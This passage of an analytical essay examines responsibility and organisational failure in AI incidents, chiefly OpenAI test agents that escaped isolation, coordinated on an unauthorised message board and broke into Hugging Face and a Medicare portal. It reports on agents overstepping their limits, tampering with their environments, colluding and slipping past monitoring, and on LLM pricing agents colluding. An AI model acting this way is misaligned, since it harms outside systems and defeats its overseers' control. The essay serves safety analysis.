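OpenAI finally reported the breach by emailing an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began verifying the report after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening.

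Four days later, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of security replied that nobody had, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. The staff member suggested advising the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

Several officials could have moved faster, but OpenAI caused most of the delay. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for publication. It makes sense to delay telling the public, since an early announcement could help attackers before the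 owner has fixed the weakness, but that is a poor reason to delay telling the owner.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said Sam Altman had admitted that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch". The minister for the public service, Katy Gallagher, accepted that the government could have handled the inbox better. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach. Both sides accepted some of the blame, which doesn't happen in many such cases.

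Nobody had faced charges by November, when the government announced its response. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, although Albanese had announced the breach to the press in New York two months earlier. They said they saw no need for further action at that stage.

The Australian government plans to create a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report security incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Government reviewers also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that they did not take reasonable steps to prevent. A prosecutor could then focus on the company's precautions, without having to find an employee who meant to break into a system.

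At the time of the breach, disclosing such an incident was entirely up to the company, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. Each could have set its own strict reporting deadline without waiting for a law.

### Is nobody responsible?

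Matthias's argument is a weak excuse for the companies in these cases. They may not have been able to predict exactly what their models would do, but they knew that this was uncertain. Anthropic writes that developers test models before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for the fence because they cannot predict whom it will attack. A responsibility gap is more plausible where a machine causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, but by the summer of 2026 there was reason to expect unauthorised access by an AI agent.

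Thompson also argued that when many officials contribute to an outcome, each remains answerable for their own part unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault. Involving more people does not necessarily make each one less responsible. If three people are pushing a parked car off a cliff and a fourth joins in, the first three are no less guilty.

This reply works well for the people at OpenAI who knew about the Medicare breach and could have told the affected system's owner sooner, but less well for whoever left an internet connection on at Irregular. That may have been a minor slip of the kind everyone makes, and it may deserve only minor blame. If small mistakes together cause a large harm, blaming each person for their own mistake may leave much of the harm unaccounted for.

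The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible if it faces a significant choice, can understand what is at stake and controls what it does. A company might meet all three conditions and reach a decision that none of its members would have made. Suppose three managers must decide whether a test is safe to run, and agree that it is safe only if the environment is sealed, the monitoring works and the instructions are clear.

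| | Is the environment sealed? | Does the monitoring work? | Are the instructions clear? | Is the test safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote directly on whether the test is safe, the company will not run it. But if they vote on each condition separately and the company goes ahead when all three pass, it will run a test that every manager believes is unsafe. Each manager answered honestly, and none of them alone made the decision. The company chose this procedure, and could instead have let any one manager stop the test. It makes sense to hold the company responsible for that choice.

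Holding a company responsible does not excuse the people in it, and List and Pettit do not claim that it does. A critic might still worry that individuals can hide behind the company, for example when shareholders pay the fine while the executive who set the deadline keeps a bonus. But holding the company responsible can also give it a reason to find out which of its people could have prevented the harm.

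Their reply is less useful when the harm arises between organisations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can each answer for their own tests, and Irregular can answer for its environments. But no single organisation covered all five and could have decided whether four rivals should rely on the same tester. Critch and Russell argue that auditing companies one at a time will miss dangers that come from how they interact, and that humanity will eventually need institutions that can examine those interactions as a whole. Australia's planned reporting duty is much more modest, but it would at least specify which company must report first.

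## How do organisations come to accept dangers they once refused?

Nobody noticed at the time that Irregular had left an internet connection on. In other cases people do notice a danger, discuss it and carry on, sometimes for years. Three accounts of industrial disaster offer reasons why organisations with capable staff and written safety rules still have terrible accidents.

### Accidents built into the system

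The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his account after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. The pumps that supplied cooling water stopped, and the backup pumps could not help because someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. It appeared to have closed because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling that it needed.

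In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such events to two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, in which each step follows so quickly or rigidly from the last that nobody can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetabling error. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought that any such system would eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff were. He called these accidents normal because they come from the system's design, even if they are rare.

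Adding safety devices may not help, because each device can interact with the rest of the system. Better management may not help either, because staff need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but in a tightly coupled system they must also follow central orders at once. The theory's main weakness is that nobody has a reliable way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to call a system complex after it has failed.

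### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, gave up that assumption.

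In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, engineers found that gas had burned away more than a millimetre of one ring. They investigated, and flights continued. When similar damage appeared in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 2.3 millimetres, and a test showed that it would still seal with 2.4 millimetres missing. NASA now had a figure for acceptable damage, although the design had allowed none. In January 1985, after an unusually cold launch, gas got past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol reported that the cold had made this more likely but that the risk was acceptable. That April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA imposed a restriction that should have stopped further launches until engineers had solved the problem, then waived it for every flight that followed.

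On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the rings were colder than 12°C, their temperature at the cold launch a year earlier. NASA managers objected that the evidence was weak, since gas had also got past a ring on one of the warmest flights. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, but a senior manager told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". Four managers then approved the launch without polling the engineers. The officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the dispute.

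The evidence was stronger than anyone in the discussion realised, because the engineers' charts left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights with the rings at about 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 19°C or above.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, although many accounts blame them for breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Each decision passed the proper reviews and accepted only slightly more risk than the last, and each safe flight seemed to confirm that the decision had been right. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. If the true chance of losing a shuttle was one in 25 on each flight, NASA had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before Challenger.

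In February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Many of the people at NASA had changed since Challenger, so the repeated pattern supports Vaughan's emphasis on shared culture. Perrow disagreed with her about Challenger and put more weight on managers' power to overrule engineers. He did not consider it a normal accident, because the engineers had predicted the fault.

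### Moving towards an unseen boundary

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how an organisation can drift towards an accident without any warning or meeting. He pictured daily work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which lie bankruptcy, a workload that staff cannot cope with, and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and staff find easier methods to avoid exhaustion, and both tend to move work towards the accident boundary. People feel costs and tiredness every day, but they usually cannot see how close an accident is.

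One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge. The captain could not see the doors and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers had refused. A sister ship had once sailed with its doors open and come to no harm.

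Backups make this kind of drift harder to see. If an officer doesn't check the doors but somebody else has closed them, nothing goes wrong, so whether the shortcut is safe depends on what other people are skipping that day.

The accounts suggest different remedies. Perrow thought society should abandon some systems, including nuclear power, and redesign others so that their parts were less tightly linked. Vaughan's account implies a need for outsiders who have not grown used to the danger, and for objections that can stop a launch. Rasmussen wanted to make the boundary of safe operation visible, so that people would know when they were near it.

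### What aircraft carriers do differently

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. On an aircraft carrier, jets land on a short, crowded deck near fuel and bombs, and much of the crew is young and soon moves on, yet serious accidents are rare. Anyone on deck can stop a landing, and in an emergency a junior sailor who knows the problem can direct more senior ones. In one often-told case, a sailor on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases ashore until the tool was found, and the next day the sailor's superiors commended him.

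Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations treat small irregularities as problems to deal with, value maintenance as well as invention, and make clear who is accountable for each decision.

Their record does not refute Perrow. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons, which had never detonated by accident. He found a long series of near misses, some of which officials had explained away. The carriers' good habits also came partly from past accidents. The navy changed its training after a fire on the carrier Forrestal killed 134 sailors in 1967.

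AI developers would find these habits hard to copy. A carrier crew repeats the same operation thousands of times with equipment it understands, while a frontier developer replaces its main model every few months. A developer that pauses also risks losing customers, a risk a navy doesn't face when it sends its planes ashore in peacetime. AI companies also have less practice at learning from near misses. METR has urged them to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder.

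La Porte and Paula Consolini observed that high-reliability organisations avoid learning by trial and error where one error could be catastrophic. By contrast, Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports Sam Altman's view that exposing AI to real use is the only known way to make it safe, because some risks appear only in real use. This is reasonable for a chatbot that flatters people, since a company can withdraw it. It does not explain the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test driven mainly by a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

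### The Boeing 737 MAX

Competitive industries can be reliable, since airlines compete hard and fatal crashes are very rare. But two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The new plane had larger engines, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX. If they did need it, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft.

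MCAS was originally weak and meant for rare situations. In 2016, Boeing made it about four times as strong and let it act at low speeds, where it relied on a single sensor. Boeing also asked the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing cited the system's success on a military tanker as evidence of safety, though the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

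The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. A US House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

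Indonesian investigators listed nine factors behind the Lion Air crash, including reliance on one sensor, a lack of information for pilots, a wrongly calibrated sensor and failings by the airline and crew. In its September 2020 report, the House committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

The FAA also knowingly accepted some of the danger. In December 2018, after the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later, and the United States then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

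Rasmussen's model fits this history well, since pressure to cut costs and meet schedules pushed many separate decisions the same way. But gradual drift does not explain all of it, because people who hide a danger have not come to see it as normal. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them.

### What OpenAI had noticed before July

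The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. The agents under test should have been isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that staff had come across parts of this behaviour three times before the attack.

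| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
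| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity | Staff connected it to the break-in on 20 July and stopped the tests |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after it started, and about eight weeks after the first sign that agents were getting onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

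OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not. The leaders treated the incident as a software fault and repaired it competently. Vaughan found something similar at NASA and called it structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can hide a danger even when nobody means to hide it.

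OpenAI also had evidence that it did not examine until later. It used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning elsewhere, but not on these tests. It later found in its records that agents had tampered with their surroundings more and more often during a training run for the model that led the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The test was also poorly maintained. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. High-reliability organisations value unglamorous maintenance such as removing broken tasks.

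After the attack, OpenAI wrote clearer rules on when to report a concern, who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Infobae reports that the company moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work. When OpenAI replayed the July attack under its expanded monitoring, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The test was easy to pass because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like.

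### A second breach in September

On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet again. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before an alert led staff to them.

Stopping the run took much longer. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule less than four weeks earlier. Staff may not have broken the rule, because it covers only the most severe alerts and OpenAI considered this breach much less serious than some earlier ones. But such a rule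 is meant to settle in advance what people should do when they are unsure.

In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. The company then paused work on its most capable models, abandoned the training of this one, and added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the breach. After the alert of 27 June, it had let the test continue, so by September it was clearly less tolerant of warning signs.

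### Is this drift, or does it only look like drift?

Kroll and colleagues argue that in most disasters, people knew about the danger beforehand and did not act on it. They find six recurring faults: organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test for hours so that the reactor could keep powering factories with production quotas to meet. The test was left to a night shift that did not recognise the danger.

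They see the same faults in AI companies, which may give safety reviewers no veto and treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety. This is plausible but rests mostly on analogy. Vaughan could read NASA's internal records and interview the people involved, but no outsider has published a comparable study of a frontier AI developer.

To show that deviance had become normal at OpenAI, we would need evidence of a standard, a known departure from it, a decision to accept the departure, and acceptance because earlier departures had done no harm. The public record contains the first three. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, responders knew by 27 June that they were not, and on-call staff let the test continue. But nobody outside the company knows why the staff did so. They may have grown used to agents misbehaving, or they may have misread something they had never seen before. Altman recalls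 a security employee telling him, when the scale of the attack became clear, that nobody in the world had seen anything like it. Standards also had less time to slip than at NASA, where they slipped over more than four years. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the attack.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Security tools raise many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not said how many its staff dealt with that June. If there were hundreds, letting one test continue was an ordinary mistake. If there were only a few, and several were about agents escaping their limits, the choice would look much more like the decision to launch Challenger.

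The investigations so far cannot settle this. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which is the evidence needed for an account like Vaughan's.

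California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a more serious accusation in a lawsuit, which claims that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough oversight, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports a further claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but disclosed only 27 of those incidents. Altman rejects the state's account, though he calls the attack "a complete mistake". If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI's staff had many chances to get used to such incidents, and their messages to one another from the time would show whether they did.

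## Can AI systems that each work as intended cause a disaster together?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things OpenAI never wanted, but most of the trading programs involved in the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 did what their owners had set them to do. On the afternoon of 6 May, share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators could reconstruct the crash almost second by second.

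### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and buy orders for the E-mini had fallen 55% since the morning.

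| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-speed trading firms, which have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
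| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadies and starts to rise |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many buyers have left the stock market, and some shares sell for a cent or for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back to realistic levels |

The fund company had set its program to sell contracts each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This is normally a cautious rule, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if high-speed firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, though no new buyer has arrived. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, partly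 because people handled some of the orders and the programs took account of price.

The high-speed firms also followed a sensible rule of never holding many contracts for long. Other traders spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, which is how they normally keep prices in the two markets in line. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that the high-speed firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last orders at each price before slower traders could.

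Some of the worst damage came from a safety measure. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, so that staff could check what was happening. One firm could stop without harming the market, but when many stopped at once, sellers found nobody to trade with except at placeholder prices that no one had expected to use. The exchange's five-second stop, which briefly loosened what Perrow would call a tightly coupled system, worked far better because it applied to everyone.

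CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said that its markets "functioned properly" that day and that the big sale was only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. CME had an interest in defending its markets, but the official report largely supports its account. Investigators who had tested each program separately might have found little wrong with any of them.

### How big was it, and why could it be undone?

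Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, told a Senate subcommittee two weeks later that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had dropped 573 points, or about 5.5%, in the five minutes to 2:47 pm (Schapiro, 2010, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. It closed down 3.2%, a large loss for one day but not a historic one.

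Later accounts of the Flash Crash often get the figures wrong. Fortune (2016) describes a 1,000-point nosedive in four and a half minutes. The Dow did fall to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, but it had lost over 400 of those points before the plunge began. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from the financial industry association SIFMA, reports that more than 20,000 stocks and funds traded at prices 60% away from their earlier values. The official figure is 20,000 *trades*, in just over 300 stocks and funds, and only about 8,000 stocks and funds were trading that day.

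Critch and Russell write that the algorithms wiped over $1 trillion off the market and that people stepped in afterwards to reverse the damage. That is a fair estimate of the paper losses at the lowest point, but most of the value returned within minutes. People also played a smaller part in the recovery than they suggest, because software had stopped the fall before anyone could have understood it.

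That evening, the exchanges cancelled trades in 326 stocks and funds made at prices at least 60% above or below their earlier level. A sale at half price did not qualify, so the seller still bore the loss. But most of the harm could be undone because it consisted of changes to prices and records of ownership, and the companies behind the shares still had the same factories and customers.

One trader's conduct complicates the claim that nobody meant harm. Navinder Sarao, who worked in London, had been trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reports that he admitted charges of contributing to the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention. A study co-written by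 a former SEC commissioner found it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash. Even if they contributed, he wanted to make money from small price movements and had no reason to want the whole market to collapse.

### Price-fixing without an agreement

AI systems can also harm people by cooperating with each other. The haggling agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained took money from each other, but rival sellers can both gain by keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

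Suppose n sellers of the same product could share a profit of 100 a week by all charging a high price. A seller that undercut the others would take nearly the whole 100 that week, but the others would then cut their prices until nobody made a profit. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Keeping the high price is worth (100/n) × 1/(1 − δ) to each seller, so undercutting does not pay as long as:

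δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers can keep the price high if each values next week's dollar at 50 cents or more. With ten sellers, the minimum rises to 90 cents. If one of two sellers values next week's dollar at only 40 cents, a half share of 50 every week is worth 83 to it today, so it prefers to undercut the other seller and take the full 100 now.

Real businesses value next week's money almost as highly as today's, so in theory even ten sellers could keep prices high together. The hard part is doing so without talking to one another. Calvano and three fellow economists showed in 2020 that simple algorithms could do it, starting with no knowledge of the market and learning by trial and error. Two algorithms captured 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over ordinary competition, three captured 64% and four captured 56%. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its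 rival cut prices too, a punishment nobody had programmed, and then both gradually raised them again.

Those algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, more than any shop could run. Language models seem to need far fewer. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents' prices rose above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went, and the agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the experiment was designed to test whether prices could rise this way without anyone intending it.

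In the United States, competitors who agree to fix prices commit a crime, but high prices alone do not prove an agreement. A shopkeeper who told an AI agent to maximise long-term profit may not have made an agreement with anyone.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that the effect would probably not survive in real markets, where firms use different models, instructions and data. If agents differ in patience, the less patient one has more reason to undercut, as in the example above. This is a good objection to experiments in which identical agents face each other, but it would be weaker if most sellers bought their agents from the same few developers.

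Some evidence also comes from real markets, mostly involving older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews it and cites a study of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A regulator who examined a single station's software might therefore have seen nothing to worry about.

### The same mistake everywhere

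Suppose 100 electricity companies use AI to forecast demand, and each forecast is badly wrong on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, an average of one company a day has a bad forecast, and it can buy power from its neighbours. The chance that ten or more companies have bad forecasts on the same day is less than one in a million. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, then on one day in 100 every forecast is wrong and no company has power to spare. Each company's forecasts are wrong equally often in both cases, so no company could detect the difference by checking only its own.

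Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Each company affected had made a sensible decision to buy CrowdStrike's software, but the damage was widespread because so many had bought the same product.

Buying AI from different developers may protect less against shared mistakes than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' wrong answers on standard tests. According to the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, the study covered more than 350 models, and when two of them both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.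 One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is worrying because companies tend to choose accurate models for important work. It also limits the value of using one model to check another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but it was outvoted when enough of the others made the same mistake.

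Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with how developers build models. A badly worded question can lead everyone to the same wrong answer, and occasionally the official answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some confident errors, though it tested only 46 questions and some results were not statistically significant. People who learned from the same textbook also make the same mistakes, so we would need to compare models with groups of human experts on the same tasks to know how much resilience is lost when AI replaces them.

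### Why might an army automate before it is ready?

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that military superiority is not the same as security. He expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to produce accidents and unplanned effects, especially as they interact. A commander who understands these risks can still feel compelled to use the technologies.

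An air defence unit might have four minutes to respond to an incoming missile, and its staff might need three of them to identify the target and approve a shot. If the rival's automated systems cut the warning time to one minute, human approval comes too late. The commander can let software decide or accept that the unit may be destroyed. The commander can't wait for proof that the rival has automated, because that proof might be the first attack. The rival sees the preparations and reasons the same way. Foreign Affairs (2019) warned for this reason that the perception of a race could push every country to deploy unsafe systems.

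The commander may not have time to test the software properly. Even with enough time, testing would be difficult because the most important question is how the software would behave against the rival's software, which is secret.

In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Accidents like these give armed forces a strong incentive to make their own weapons reliable. But by Dafoe's reasoning, an army in a close race will take more care over faults that could lose it a battle than over the risk that its systems and the enemy's will together start a war.

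Suppose two countries use AI systems to set their forces' readiness. Country A's system raises readiness by 1.5 steps for every step it detects on the other side, and country B's raises it by 0.6. Each full exchange multiplies an alarm by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a false alarm dies away. B then updates its software to respond with 0.8 steps instead. B's system still answers every move with a smaller one, and its engineers could reasonably call it restrained. But each exchange now multiplies an alarm by 1.2, so after ten exchanges it is about six times as large. Diplomats would have more than a week to intervene if each exchange took a day, but effectively no time if each took a second. Foreign Policy (2018) called this kind of rapid escalation a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the trading pauses that stock exchanges use.

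### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play governments. The best-known of these studies, published in 2024, tested five models in simulated 14-day crises. In each run, one model played all eight fictional countries, which chose each day from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model in the 2024 study escalated at first, none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation, and they tended to build up their weapons. Their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern.

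These results are a good reason not to put such a model in charge of an army, but they are weaker evidence about real crises. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than today's. They may have escalated because the books and articles they were trained on cover crises that ended in war more than the many that did not. A model playing every country also faces copies of itself, whereas real rivals would probably use different systems.

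The same summary describes a later test in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Since escalation varies with the model and the role it is given, a government could choose a more careful model or instruct one to be more careful. But it could also unknowingly choose an aggressive one if it compared models only on how well they analysed intelligence reports.

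Newer work tests stronger models in more varied situations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that frontier models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises, which makes it harder to dismiss escalation as the result of poor reasoning. A skilled strategist may still escalate if that seems the best way to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, so it gives models more chances to show restraint.

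We also need to know what people would do in the same position. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed on many specific choices. Neither the models nor the experts had any reason to fear dying in a nuclear war, so the comparison leaves out how that fear might affect decisions in a real crisis.

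### What would make it a catastrophe?

The flash crash affected a whole national market, but almost everyone involved could afford the loss, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, and a trading pause came in time. To be catastrophic, a similar event would have to affect something a society cannot do without, cause irreversible damage, and leave people no chance to intervene.

Price-fixing by AI agents is the least likely of these dangers to meet those conditions. It could make many people poorer, but the harm would take months and show up in prices, and a court could order refunds. A fault shared by many AI systems is more dangerous, and the danger depends on what people let those systems control. If every hospital's scheduling assistant failed on the same morning, staff could go back to paper, provided they still knew how. If the same fault shut down power stations and damaged their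 equipment, repairs could take months.

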